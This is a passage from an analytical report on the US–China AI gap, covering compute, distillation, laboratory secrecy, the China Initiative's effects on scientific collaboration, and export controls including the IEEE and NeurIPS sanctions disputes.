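A shortage of compute encourages researchers to look for ways to save it, and DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm is one result. Researchers also lose less when an unproven idea fails in a small training run. But testing ideas takes compute too. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and some inventions, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Rich laboratories can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI concludes that the rich laboratories, which produced the transformer and the first reasoning models, probably have the advantage in invention.

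#### Replicating

Laboratories keep their methods secret to stop rivals from replicating their work. Epoch AI accepts that replication works, citing AlphaFold 2 and o1, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need. Rich laboratories can also copy poor ones, which is easy when the poor ones publish.

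A footnote in the essay mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, a strong laboratory with plenty of compute hardly needed the unpublished details.

#### Distilling

Of the three, only distillation clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. How much compute it saves is uncertain. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and matching their scores on one mathematics test without distillation would have taken at least hundreds of times as much training compute. On a science test, it would have taken only several times as much. Broader comparisons suggest modest savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but only partly because of distillation. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation can cut the compute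 a laboratory needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Distillation does not take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to 100 billion tokens if each exchange were 10,000 tokens long.

Distillation has limits. Smaller student models lose more of the teacher's ability. On AIME 2024, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, far below R1. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks but worse on other work, and a model still needs its own reinforcement learning to learn to reason in many settings. American companies can prevent rivals from distilling their best models by refusing to sell access to them.

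Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the gap in capability has stayed steady because the gap in compute probably has too. It has estimated the compute used to train many individual models, and by that measure the gap has grown somewhat, but it lacks data on the laboratories' total compute.

### Departing staff, intruders and original work

Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, addressed the same question before the Senate in April 2026. Her written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that looked like attempts at distillation. Toner considered this strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought distillation was probably not the main reason they keep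 up, because it mostly supplies training data and cannot copy a whole model.

She considered several other factors at least as important. One is that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". Another is that a valuable training method may fit in a few sentences, which researchers remember when they change employers. A third is theft. In 2023 somebody broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. None of these incidents shows that stolen information went into a Chinese model, but they do show that unpublished methods can leak.

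Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts much more weight on distillation. It argues that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have stayed close by distilling American models and getting around the controls on American chips. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both. The company has a commercial interest in this, because it sells the models that its rivals are copying. But Anthropic and Epoch AI both argue that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so a lead in compute tends to become a lead in methods.

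There is also independent evidence that distillation is common. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. The review found that Chinese organisations are using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

The checks American companies use to block distillation also catch some legitimate customers. Toner warned that some countermeasures could make these companies less competitive. She also opposed citing trade secrets to withhold test results and safety analyses from the government and the public, because that information overlaps very little with the methods rivals want.

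### Two explanations for a steady gap

Secrecy may have done little to slow Chinese laboratories, or it may have slowed them considerably, so that they would have caught up without it. A simple model shows why the size of the gap is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Suppose that a model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that methods become about three times as efficient each year, and that growth in compute matters about as much. Together these multiply effective compute by ten each year, so a tenfold disadvantage is worth 12 months. A delay in learning new methods counts for half its length, because methods contribute half the progress:

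months behind = 12 × log₁₀(compute ratio / gain from distillation) + 0.5 × months of delay in methods

If American laboratories have ten times the compute and distillation makes up for a factor of 4, Chinese models would be 4.8 months behind even if every method reached them immediately. A four-month delay in methods would add 2 months, bringing the total to 6.8. But if distillation makes up for a factor of only 2.5, the total is 7.2 months with no delay. Both results are close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, and nobody knows the gain from distillation precisely enough to choose between them.

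#### The case that secrecy did little

The lag did not grow as American laboratories became more secretive, at least for released models. It averaged seven months from 2023 and was about five in July 2026. As section 7 describes, Chinese researchers also matched o1 much sooner than they had matched GPT-3, although OpenAI had disclosed far less about o1. A steady shortage of compute can explain a steady lag, so secrecy may account for none of it.

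Secrecy could still have had a small effect. In the model above, withholding every method for four months delays a rival by only two months, which is less than the difference between the indexes in the table.

#### The case that secrecy kept the gap open

Chinese laboratories became much stronger over these years. They published more of the world's leading research, more of them built large models, and they learned to distil, or train their models on the outputs of others. Following is also usually easier than leading, because the leader's results show which directions are worth trying. These advantages should have narrowed the gap with American laboratories, so if the gap stayed open, something else was widening it. The possible causes are American secrecy, chip controls, the enormous growth of American spending on compute, and American laboratories' use of their own models to speed up research.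 These all happened at once, so the trend alone can't show how much each contributed.

#### A loss that both sides share

The gap could also stay the same because secrecy slowed both countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold their methods from one another as well as from China, so each must repeat some of the others' experiments. If secrecy delayed every advance of 2025 by three months in both countries, the gap would be the same as it would have been with open publication. An unchanged gap therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that secrecy slowed American research.

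The gap also doesn't show what would happen if American progress stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. The larger the American part, the more Chinese progress would slow if American laboratories slowed down. A five-month lag therefore doesn't mean that China would catch up after a five-month American pause.

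### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made the best-known argument for strict security at the laboratories. He wrote that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances, and that nearly all progress at the frontier now happened inside them. If they could keep their secrets, he expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones, with an advantage in methods equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. But he thought their security was so poor that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of people knew the important secrets and that employees talked about them at parties.

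He proposed vetting and monitoring the few dozen people who need the details of each breakthrough, and eventually moving the work into government-protected facilities. This would slow American research, but he thought it better to advance at 90% of full speed and keep the lead than to have every advance stolen immediately.

When the 24 months ended in mid-2026, Chinese models were about five months behind on Epoch's index. If effective compute grows tenfold per year, even a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about a factor of 4. That is less than the factor of 10 that Aschenbrenner gave as the minimum value of the secrets, before counting the American advantage in chips.

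Aschenbrenner could reply that Chinese laboratories kept up because the secrets leaked, as he predicted. His forecast is hard to test because he could also have explained China falling behind by saying that the secrets had held. Testing it requires evidence of how particular methods reached China. For the reasoning model, the most important breakthrough of the period, the evidence in section 7 points mainly to independent work. Aschenbrenner mentioned reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthroughs, but he underrated the chance that Chinese researchers would find the same methods themselves.

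He was right that the laboratories would publish less and that rivals would try to take what they withheld, but he did not foresee how useful distillation would be. Laboratories can't prevent distillation by keeping their methods secret, because a rival only needs to use the product.

He also cited the story that the German atomic programme went in the wrong direction because Fermi withheld his graphite measurement, but withholding it probably caused little delay (see section 5).

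### Evidence that could decide between them

The most direct test would compare methods that American laboratories published with similar ones that they withheld. Researchers would need to know when American and Chinese laboratories first used each method, but the laboratories keep those dates private. The extra time that Chinese laboratories took to adopt the withheld methods would be an estimate of how long secrecy delayed them. American laboratories probably withhold their most valuable methods, which rivals also work hardest to find, so the comparison would understate the effect of secrecy.

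Researchers could also compare Chinese laboratories with Mistral in France. Mistral has far less compute than OpenAI and cannot read OpenAI's unpublished methods either, but it can buy American chips legally. If Mistral lags as far behind as a Chinese laboratory with the same amount of compute, the gap can be explained without chip controls or anything else specific to China. To separate the effects of secrecy and compute, researchers would also need each laboratory's total compute by year, which Epoch AI lacks.

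The value of distillation may soon be clearer, because American companies have become better at blocking it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) missed the planned November 2026 release of its next large model, GLM-5.5. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. A new American rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to at least 12.

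These accounts suggest that losing access to models and chips can disrupt a Chinese laboratory's plans within weeks, though they come from a few unnamed people, and the companies may have missed deadlines for other reasons. Nobody has shown a similar effect from the methods American laboratories have withheld since 2023. Access to models and access to chips were restricted at almost the same time, so the size of the gap in 2027 will not show which restriction mattered more. Comparing laboratories that relied mainly on distillation with laboratories that relied mainly on rented chips might show this, if there were enough of each. American companies could help by releasing their records of which laboratories were distilling their models, and how much, before the safeguards improved.

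## Investigations of scientists with ties to China

From 2018 the US government investigated scientists with ties to China, which made it risky for American scientists to work with Chinese colleagues. The American companies in section 8 chose to withhold their methods, but these scientists could still publish their results, and anyone in China could read them. The investigations therefore show what happens when researchers in two countries can read one another's papers but find it harder to work together.

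### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter what he called increasing Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors brought 77 cases, according to an *MIT Technology Review* tally used in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). Only a small share included charges under the Economic Espionage Act (*Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). In many of the others, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese affiliations or income while receiving US federal funds.

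Many of the best-known cases collapsed. Prosecutors dropped charges against the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2022, although a month earlier a jury had convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to China. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the initiative had found little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China. The Justice Department announced the end of the initiative in early 2022.

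The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, began its own inquiries in August 2018. Its director, Francis Collins, asked universities to look into foreign funding that their scientists had not disclosed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and that about 90% concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. The inquiries lasted six years. According to *Pandora's Box*, a later director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that they had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

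These numbers are small beside the 99,000 US researchers who, by Aghion and colleagues' count, worked with Chinese colleagues in 2018, so any large effect on research must have come mainly from fear of becoming the next case. In a 2021 survey that Aghion and colleagues cite, 16% of scientists at leading US universities who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often because of the China Initiative. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found widespread fear, which led some to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants.

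### Chinese scientists who lost American partners

Aghion and colleagues studied the effect in China, in a paper first circulated in 2023 as *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*. They compared 23,662 scientists in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. Both groups had published at similar rates before 2018, and the American measures threatened only the first group's partnerships.

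By 2021, the scientists with American partners were publishing about 1% fewer papers than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have, a difference that could be due to chance. But citations to their work fell by 6%, and the number of papers they published in the most cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%. Citations from other Chinese researchers fell too, so American reluctance to cite Chinese work can't explain the decline.

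These scientists found new partners outside the United States, but the new partners had lower academic standing. Aghion and colleagues measured standing by the h-index, which is 20 for a scientist with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. The average h-index of the scientists' co-authors fell, and the gap had not begun to close by 2021.

The loss was also larger than the Americans' share of the work. The estimated loss in top journals was about four times that share. For a paper with one American among four authors, that would mean losing the whole paper instead of a quarter of it. As after 1914, the best researchers lost the most. The most cited third of the scientists lost about 13% of their citations, and the middle third lost about 6%.

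How much this reduced China's total research output is uncertain. The measured losses equal about 1% of the country's papers in top journals, but the sample covers only the roughly 5% of Chinese researchers who depended most on American partners and had none in Europe. Aghion and colleagues also made a rough estimate for all Chinese researchers. The American share of authorship on China's top-journal papers fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021, while the European share held steady. If each lost point reduced output by 4%, as in the sample, China lost about 20% of its top-journal papers. That is probably too high, because scientists who depended less on Americans should have found them easier to replace. Li and Wang, using a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect per scientist.

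### American scientists who had worked with China

Jia and colleagues studied life scientists in the United States who led their own research. They compared 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the number of papers the first group published in PubMed, the main medical index, fell by about 2% relative to the second group, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

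These scientists did not offset the decline in their joint work with China by working more with other countries. The decline was no worse at universities where the press had reported investigations than elsewhere, which again suggests that fear of investigation mattered more than the investigations themselves.

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists to find out why. The NIH had suspended two scientists' funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to equipment in China or to a source of good students, or had changed topics to avoid needing Chinese colleagues. Several said they would not start new projects with China, and the full effect of that would take years to show up in published papers.

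A fall in citations doesn't prove that the research got worse. Chinese researchers cite work from their own country heavily (see section 2), so an American scientist who stops writing papers with Chinese colleagues may lose readers in China even if the work is just as good. This can't be the whole explanation, because citations also fell for papers these scientists wrote without Chinese co-authors. Some people may also have become less willing to cite these scientists at all.

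The investigations seem to have slowed research in both the United States and China. In the fields where Jia and colleagues found the largest effects on American scientists, the total number of papers grew more slowly in these two countries than in 48 others. The link between larger effects and slower growth was somewhat stronger for China.

### Students and scientists of Chinese descent

Flynn and colleagues studied a longer period of tension, starting with the American presidential campaign of 2016. They used the online CVs of 129,223 doctoral students in science and engineering, and inferred from names which students were ethnically Chinese. After 2016, these students' likelihood of entering an American doctoral programme fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. This is a fall of about 15%, since about 24% of all the students went to the United States. The fall was larger,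 at 5.7 points, among those from top universities. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became about 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States.

Most of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, and there was no sign that more of them stayed in China. So Britain, Canada and Australia gained some of the researchers that the United States lost.

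Flynn and colleagues examined 2.1 million papers by teams based in China. The share of references to American work fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the share to British work. For recent papers among the most cited 1%, it fell by 3.2 points. American teams cited Chinese research as much as before, relative to British teams. Chinese researchers used less American work even though nobody had stopped them from reading it, perhaps because they had fewer contacts to tell them about it.

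Using less American work did not measurably reduce Chinese scientists' output. Those who had relied on American research published 2.4% fewer papers than similar scientists who had relied on British research, a difference within the range of chance. The scientists who lost most were in the United States, where those of Chinese descent published about 8% fewer papers than matched colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Some may have moved to companies that publish little. But output also fell among people with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses, and Flynn and colleagues conclude that a sense of hostility did more harm than any particular policy.

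| Study | Scientists affected | Compared with | Papers | Influence | New partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | In China, with US co-authors | In China, with European co-authors | −1% | Citations −6% | Found, but weaker |
| Jia and colleagues | In the US, with Chinese co-authors | In the US, with other foreign co-authors | −2% | Citations −10% | Did not make up the loss |
| Flynn and colleagues | In China, relying on US research | In China, relying on British research | −2%, may be chance | No clear change | Not measured |
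| Flynn and colleagues | In the US, of Chinese descent | In the US, of other descent | −8% | −9%, weighting papers by journal | Not measured |

The two results for scientists in China concern different losses, which may explain why they appear to conflict. Aghion and colleagues followed scientists who lost co-authors, while Flynn and colleagues followed scientists who had mainly read and cited American work. Losing a co-author seems to have done more harm than reading less. The studies also cover different periods. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, only a year after the initiative began, and their year-by-year estimates were drifting downwards.

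Flynn and colleagues found that some effects began in 2016, two years before the initiative. The other two studies may therefore have measured the effects of generally worsening relations as well as those of the investigations.

### Joint research in AI

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for AI. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) is the best evidence on joint AI research. It covers 5.4 million AI papers and 362,929 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. The researchers matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and the same institution for the last author. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations within two years than the matched papers throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had this advantage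 only in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other fields of computer science.

Joint papers may do better because stronger researchers, who would write influential papers anyway, are more likely to have partners abroad. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the joint ones still did better. Joint papers also appeared more often at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers don't see the authors' names.

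Comparing papers with the same last author still leaves other explanations for the citation advantage of foreign collaboration. The foreign co-author may be unusually good, or the professor may save the best projects for foreign partners because weak ones don't justify working across twelve time zones. The investigations are a fairer test because they disrupted partnerships for political reasons. The losses that Aghion and colleagues found suggest that foreign partners do improve the work, though perhaps by less than the raw citation advantage implies.

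It is less clear whether the United States or China has more to lose in AI. AlShebli and colleagues found that American-led papers gained more from Chinese co-authors than from those of any other country they examined. Chinese-led papers did better with partners from Britain, Canada, Australia, India and South Korea than with Americans. If these differences reflect what the partners contribute, China could replace American partners more easily than the United States could replace Chinese ones, though China would need a great many British and Canadian partners.

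#### Counts of joint papers

American and Chinese researchers wrote about 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2020, according to Stanford figures in Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers published up to 2025. They place the peak of international collaboration between 2017 and 2021 and call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation".

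The pattern is similar in other technologies. Joint American and Chinese research peaked in 2019, but the United States is still China's largest partner, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*.

The investigations are only one of several causes of the decline in the joint share. Another is the growth of China's output. Chinese authors led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the share in 2020, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). When China's output grows that fast, the share written with Americans can fall even if the number of joint papers does not. The pandemic also kept researchers from meeting, and in 2020 the Chinese government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals.

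### Where Chinese AI researchers work

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up 100 researchers from a random sample of authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. All 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who went to China could be from about 5% to 18%.

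A few returning researchers can still make a large difference. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models in section 8. Including Yang, two of the ten founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

Fewer new researchers may be coming to the United States. American institutions employed or taught 59% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Chinese-born researchers made up a growing part of the sample, and more of them were staying in China. This only partly matches what Flynn and colleagues found for doctoral students in general, because those students went to other English-speaking countries instead.

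DeepSeek shows how much a Chinese laboratory can do with researchers trained in China. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 people named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had worked and studied only in China. Another 80 had at some point been at an American institution, and they were the most cited group. Hoover also reports that 70% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure is a poor estimate of how often Chinese researchers return in general, because people who write papers for a company in Hangzhou are likely to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is a better guide, because they sampled researchers who were in the United States at the start.

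Many researchers who move also keep their old contacts. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China with similar scientists in China who had not. About 54% of the movers later co-wrote papers with people in the United States, compared with 3% of those who had not moved. Among scientists who had moved from China to the United States, 42% later co-wrote papers with people in China, compared with 1.5% of those who had not moved. A researcher who leaves the United States because of an investigation may therefore keep collaborating with people there, unless fear of investigation also deters former colleagues.

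### Why a lost colleague can matter more than a lost paper

A reader who loses access to one paper can often find another on the same subject. A co-author also supplies tacit knowledge, such as which experiments have failed or whether an odd result is worth pursuing.

Aghion and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in the order of names on joint papers. In many sciences the first author does most of the work, the last author guides it and the authors in between play smaller parts. Chinese scientists whose American partners had usually been last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose partners had usually been in the middle saw almost no decline. The decline was therefore largest among scientists who had lost guidance rather than extra help.

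Last authors also bring money, equipment and a well-known name, so know-how may explain only part of that 23%. The test also left out computer science, mathematics and physics, where authors often list their names alphabetically. The effect could be smaller in AI because researchers often publish working code, where readers can find many of the answers they would otherwise ask a colleague for.

Most of the know-how for training the largest AI models is inside companies, but the NIH inquiries and the cases about undisclosed funding mainly concerned academics, so the investigations probably did little to keep that know-how from China directly. They may affect AI more by changing where students train, since doctoral students learn mostly by working with an experienced researcher for several years.

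### The case for the investigations

Flynn and colleagues, whose findings are largely critical, accept that many American policies responded to real problems, including forced technology transfer and extensive corporate espionage. Since the early 2000s, the Chinese government has run programmes to bring scientists home from abroad, such as Thousand Talents. A funding agency has good reason to ask whether a scientist it pays also works for a foreign university, because a second post affects the scientist's time, interests and duties. The agency can enforce a disclosure rule without proving theft.

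The comparison-group studies also measure only harms. If the investigations deterred a scientist from passing an unpublished result to a foreign military laboratory, citation counts would not show the benefit. CSIS, a Washington research centre, argues that reducing China's access to advanced American research may be desirable for national security regardless of the wider effects, though it wants policymakers to understand those effects.

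An official who cares mainly about America's lead could accept some loss at home if China lost more. Aghion and colleagues think it probably did, since 146,000 Chinese researchers had American partners in 2018 and only 99,000 Americans had Chinese ones. But the estimated loss of citations per person was larger in the United States, at 10% compared with 6% in China. Across each group, that is equivalent to losing all the citations of about 9,900 average American members and 8,800 average Chinese members. This comparison is very rough because the American estimate covers only life scientists, but it doesn't clearly show that China lost more.

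The investigations may also have led scientists to leave and take their know-how to China. Xie and colleagues found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning from the United States, and Jia and colleagues found signs that American scientists with Chinese partners became more likely to leave the country after 2018. Departures were already rising before the initiative, so it can't account for all of them.

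A narrower policy could keep most of the security benefit. Agencies could require scientists to disclose foreign funding, let them correct mistakes, and leave theft and deliberate fraud to prosecutors. However, ArcaMax reported that by December 2025 Congress was considering reviving the China Initiative and imposing sweeping bans on joint research.

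## Export controls, blacklists and scientific exchange

The investigations described in section 9 made American scientists wary of partners they could legally work with. Export controls go further by making some exchanges illegal without a licence. They exempt published papers and most research that scientists intend to publish (section 1), so a professor at a blacklisted Chinese university may read any American preprint. The controls still affect research because scientists also need chips, software, unpublished knowledge and colleagues, and because journals and conferences sometimes misjudge what the rules allow.

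### How trade rules reach researchers

The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American items without a licence from the Commerce Department. An American scientist may write a paper with someone at a listed university, but needs a licence to send that person a controlled chip, program or unpublished design. The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of Chinese firms on the list grew from 3 in 1997 to 345 in 2022. In 2021 the Commerce Department added seven Chinese organisations that build or run supercomputers.

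In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The Wire China's *A Really Powerful Tool* (2025) put the number of companies added at over 20,000. The department suspended the rule within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

A separate rule covers foreign nationals inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in California, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company needs the same licence it would need to send the files to China, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. The rule seldom affects university groups that publish everything, but it gives companies with secret methods a reason to keep some foreign employees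 off certain projects.

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models with public weights. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, because a rival could download something as good. A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

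Agencies that fund research have begun to use the trade lists too. *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Tang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the National Science Foundation intends to bar the projects it funds from cooperating with organisations on the Entity List or on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The Entity List, which restricts sales to the organisations on it, would then also rule them out as partners in those projects. The Pentagon also keeps a list to protect the research it sponsors from foreign influence. According to T-invariant, earlier versions covered relatively few universities, mainly ones that develop military technology. But Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that the list now includes Chinese civilian universities.

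The security argument for these lists is that civilian universities also work with military suppliers. Kharon gives the example of Fudan University, which signed a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics in July 2025. Two months later the United States put the company on the Entity List.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Controlled items sent to listed organisations | In force |
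| Extension to companies they own | The same, for owned companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Deemed exports | Controlled knowledge shared with foreign nationals in the US | In force |
| Chip controls | Advanced AI chips sent to China | In force, with case-by-case licences for some chips |
| Remote access rule | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
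| Control on model weights | Weights of the largest closed models | Never enforced, formally removed on 19 November 2026 |
| National Science Foundation ban | Joint work with listed organisations on funded projects | Announced for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 |

### The IEEE and Huawei, 2019

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which received the 1977 warning about cryptography papers (section 6), is registered in New York and publishes many of the leading engineering journals. It told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. A screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media, and the IEEE publicly confirmed the restriction on 29 May, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei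 employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*.

The IEEE was concerned because reviewers read technical work before it is published. Pandaily's *IEEE Lifts Ban on Huawei Employees* quotes the IEEE's warning of "severe legal implications" if Huawei's staff saw such work. The next day the China Computer Federation, the main Chinese society for computer scientists, suspended cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. Ten Chinese science associations then condemned the ban in an open letter.

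On 2 June, hours after that letter, the IEEE reversed its decision. Its president, José Moura, wrote in *IEEE Lifts Restrictions on Editorial and Peer Review Activities* (2019) that the society had imposed the restrictions quickly to protect volunteers and members from possible penalties while it asked the government what the rules required. The Commerce Department replied that the controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing.

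The answer is unsurprising, given the exemption for work that authors intend to publish. But a society risks a large fine if it wrongly includes a reviewer and only complaints if it wrongly excludes one, so without clear guidance, cautious lawyers will tend to advise exclusion.

### The NeurIPS dispute, 2026

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, made a similar mistake, with longer-lasting consequences. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook saying that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. It linked to a Treasury Department search tool that covers several lists with different legal effects, including one that only stops Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies. Read literally, the handbook excluded Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

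The law required much less. Americans may not provide services to the people and organisations on the Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals". According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, these services would include peer review, editing and publishing. The corrected policy bars only those on the list and people who represent or are affiliated with them. These are financial sanctions rather than export controls, so the exemption for published research that settled the IEEE's case did not settle this one.

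On 25 March, the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers to boycott NeurIPS by neither submitting nor reviewing papers, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The organisers corrected the policy two days later. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and wrote that "the responsibility for that error is ours as an organization".

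That same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, announced its own measures. According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST would stop funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirect the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It would no longer let applicants for its projects present NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements, but would still recognise the papers' influence if a Chinese society had evaluated them. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) quotes a CAST commentary that described such conferences as "tainted by political sycophancy".

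CAST kept these measures after the apology. In April a Chinese scientist who had helped to run earlier NeurIPS conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared that submitting would count against them at home. National bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. Chinese institutions presented more papers than American ones at NeurIPS in 2025, so they had more influence over the conference than they had over engineering journals in 2019.

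The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December. Comparing the authors' institutions with those from 2025 would show how many Chinese groups stayed away. Even if many did, their results might not be harder to find, because they can still post their papers online. Foreign researchers would mainly lose the chance to question them in person.

American researchers are cautious too. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university said he was very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues, even though all his research was public.

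### Listed universities and their partners

Seven Chinese universities with long ties to the defence industry, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence, were all on the Entity List by the end of 2020. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, analysed more than 20 years of their publications, including over 350,000 collaborative papers. The number of papers with American institutions rose from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while the numbers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in third countries continued to rise until 2023.

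The timing suggests that the universities replaced American partners with others, but doesn't prove that the list was the reason. The pandemic, visa refusals and the China Initiative also had effects in those years. The study doesn't compare these universities with similar ones that stayed off the list, and Lu and Xiao describe their results as preliminary. They also counted papers without measuring quality, which may have fallen if the new partners were weaker, as in section 9.

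### Listed firms and their fields

More careful studies exist for companies. Han, Jiang and Mei began by measuring how closely American and Chinese technology are connected, and summarised their work in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2026). They calculated how readily each country's patents cite the other's, compared with how readily they cite their own. In simplified form:

integration = (China's readiness to cite US patents + US readiness to cite Chinese patents) / 2

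China's dependence = China's readiness to cite US patents − US readiness to cite Chinese patents

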